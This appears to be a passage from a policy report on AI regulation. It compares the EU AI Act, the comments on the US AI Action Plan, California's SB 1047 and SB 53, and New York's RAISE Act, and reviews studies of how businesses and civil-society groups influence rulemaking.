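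Most of the large developers, including Google, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025 (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*), and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Larkfield, the invented developer, would train its model with about ten times the computation at which the stricter rules begin. It would not need a licence, but it would have to test the model for systemic risks, and a regulator could punish it for failing to, which no summit text empowers any government to do.

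The rest of the Act has been less secure. EU governments and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to simplify parts of it, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The duties for high-risk systems, which matter most to people assessed by algorithms at work or when claiming benefits, will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July.

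### Ten thousand comments on the American AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and to write an action plan within 180 days. The White House invited comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the submissions closely and used a language model to classify the whole set. They first compared two models, which agreed about 99% of the time on the type of sender and about 85% on the sender's outlook. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague.

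| Sender | Comments kept |
|---|---|
| Sixteen large technology companies | 16 |
| Smaller technology companies and investors | 249 |
| "Civil society" | 9,318 |

The last category is much wider than the usual meaning of the term, as it includes private individuals, trade associations, governments and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. The 97% share therefore mostly reflects the many members of the public who wrote in. Hundreds of their comments contained no detailed policy and opposed the way AI was developing, often because developers had trained it on artists' and writers' work without permission. The filter also removed some outright opposition, including a comment that AI had "no place in the future of America".

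Meta, Google and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules. Investors went further, with True Ventures calling compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Unlike the other large companies, Anthropic asked for compulsory tests of models if there was evidence that they threatened national security. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable audits for bias. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the public to have a say before agencies bought AI systems.

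The plan, published on 23 July, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, encouraged open models and asked the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. The first two measures fit what Meta had asked for. The third resembled Anthropic's request but did not make the evaluations compulsory. The plan did not include enforceable bias audits.

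The president had announced his aim of removing barriers before anyone commented, so the plan does not show that 16 companies had more influence than 9,318 other senders. Companies such as Meta would score high on preference attainment, because the plan was close to what they wanted, but much lower if the score took account of how close the government already was to them. The comments are better evidence that the number of submissions mattered little.

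The day before the official plan was announced, 95 groups called for a rival "People's AI Action Plan", Fortune (2025) reported. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which helped organise the call, expected the official plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The groups were far too late to change the text and probably meant to influence the press coverage. They also faced much richer opponents. Eight of the largest technology companies had spent $36 million on lobbying so far that year, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta alone spent $13.8 million and had 86 lobbyists.

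The previous administration's consultations had weaknesses too. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how three governments consulted the public about AI, including an American request for comment on open models in February and March 2024. All three governments relied heavily on their own websites, so people who don't read those sites were unlikely to respond. There was little sign of targeted outreach in the American case beyond speeches and official notices. The French consultation before the Paris summit reached more people but gave them no more influence.

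### California's failed bill and its successor

In California, an advocacy group can formally sponsor a bill, which means it helps a legislator write the bill and campaigns for it. The sponsor's role is therefore public from the start, so it is much easier to tell whether the group influenced the text.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Two of its three sponsors had also backed SB 1047.

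| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Compulsory, before training | Compulsory and public |
| Release | Prohibited if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut the model down | Compulsory | Dropped |
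| Independent audits | Every year, from 2026 | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It drops the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous releases, which companies had more reason to oppose than the threshold. Either the governor changed his mind about thresholds or they weren't his main concern.

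Between the two bills, a working group that Newsom had convened published a draft report and asked for comments. The group received more than 60 submissions, with universities, companies and civil society each sending at least a quarter, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). This was a far more even balance than in Washington. The group explained how it had used the feedback but did not say who had sent which comment, so outsiders cannot trace a change in the report to a particular sender.

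New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, so the 72-hour rule that the Strategic Foresight Group proposed in Geneva in July 2026 had both American and European precedents.

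Larkfield could comply with SB 53 fairly easily. It would have to publish its safety plan, follow it and report the break-ins, but it could train and release its model without anyone's approval. The EU, California and New York all chose disclosure and self-assessment over licences, as companies had in Seoul. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these laws include penalties.

### Whose comments change the rules

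American researchers have studied the influence of public comments on regulation for decades, because federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Their influence was greater where they sent a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias toward business.

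Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 agency rules at a less public stage, when the White House budget office reviews them. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did. Summit hosts also negotiate in private and meet company heads separately, so campaigners probably face at least as great a disadvantage at summits.

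Attention from politicians may reduce interest groups' influence on regulation. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. This is a reason to give more weight to the Swiss members of parliament who want the Geneva summit to address extreme risks than to another open letter.

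Lobbying may also matter most before there is a text to comment on. *Ex Parte* (2014) argues that groups use this early stage to put subjects on an agency's agenda and to keep them off. The Future of Life Institute's record fits this argument. The institute wrote to European lawmakers before any draft mentioned general-purpose AI and got much of the scope it wanted, but it wrote to summit hosts late in their preparations.

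A group can also make up for a lack of money by choosing its allies well. In work discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially from coalitions of very different organisations. The red-lines campaign is such a coalition, unlike the mainly safety-focused groups that signed the Paris Call in November.

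A minister's thanks are weak evidence that a recommendation influenced policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect themselves in court. Summit hosts don't face that legal risk, but they have other reasons to appear responsive.

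Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 American requests for comment on AI. At equal length, comments from civil-society groups contained 2.3 times as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research about eight times as often. The researchers had expected that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. The difference in citations should favour civil society, since former environmental regulators told another research team that they valued data and technical advice. But Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies used the evidence, and they excluded attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. Companies may also cite less because they make their case through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

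*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews from early 2024 about the other routes by which companies influence policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and a foundation, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy (13) and influence over academics (10). Most worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which counts somewhat against the theory that large developers want licences to shut out competitors. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy. The counts are a guide to informed opinion but can't measure influence, because the sample was small and the interviewer showed people a list of possible routes before asking which mattered.

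Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about large international AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence (University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*) and found 249 instances. Their evidence bears more directly on the summits than any from American rulemaking, but journalists are more likely to report a company's pressure on a minister than a minister's refusal. Researchers would need to run a similar search for campaigners' influence to compare it with that of companies.

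A summit host has no legal duty to answer the submissions it receives, and neither did the White House when it asked for comments on its action plan. Switzerland could still choose to publish the submissions for the Geneva summit with their dates and give reasons for accepting or rejecting the main requests. Researchers could then study a summit the way they already study federal rules.
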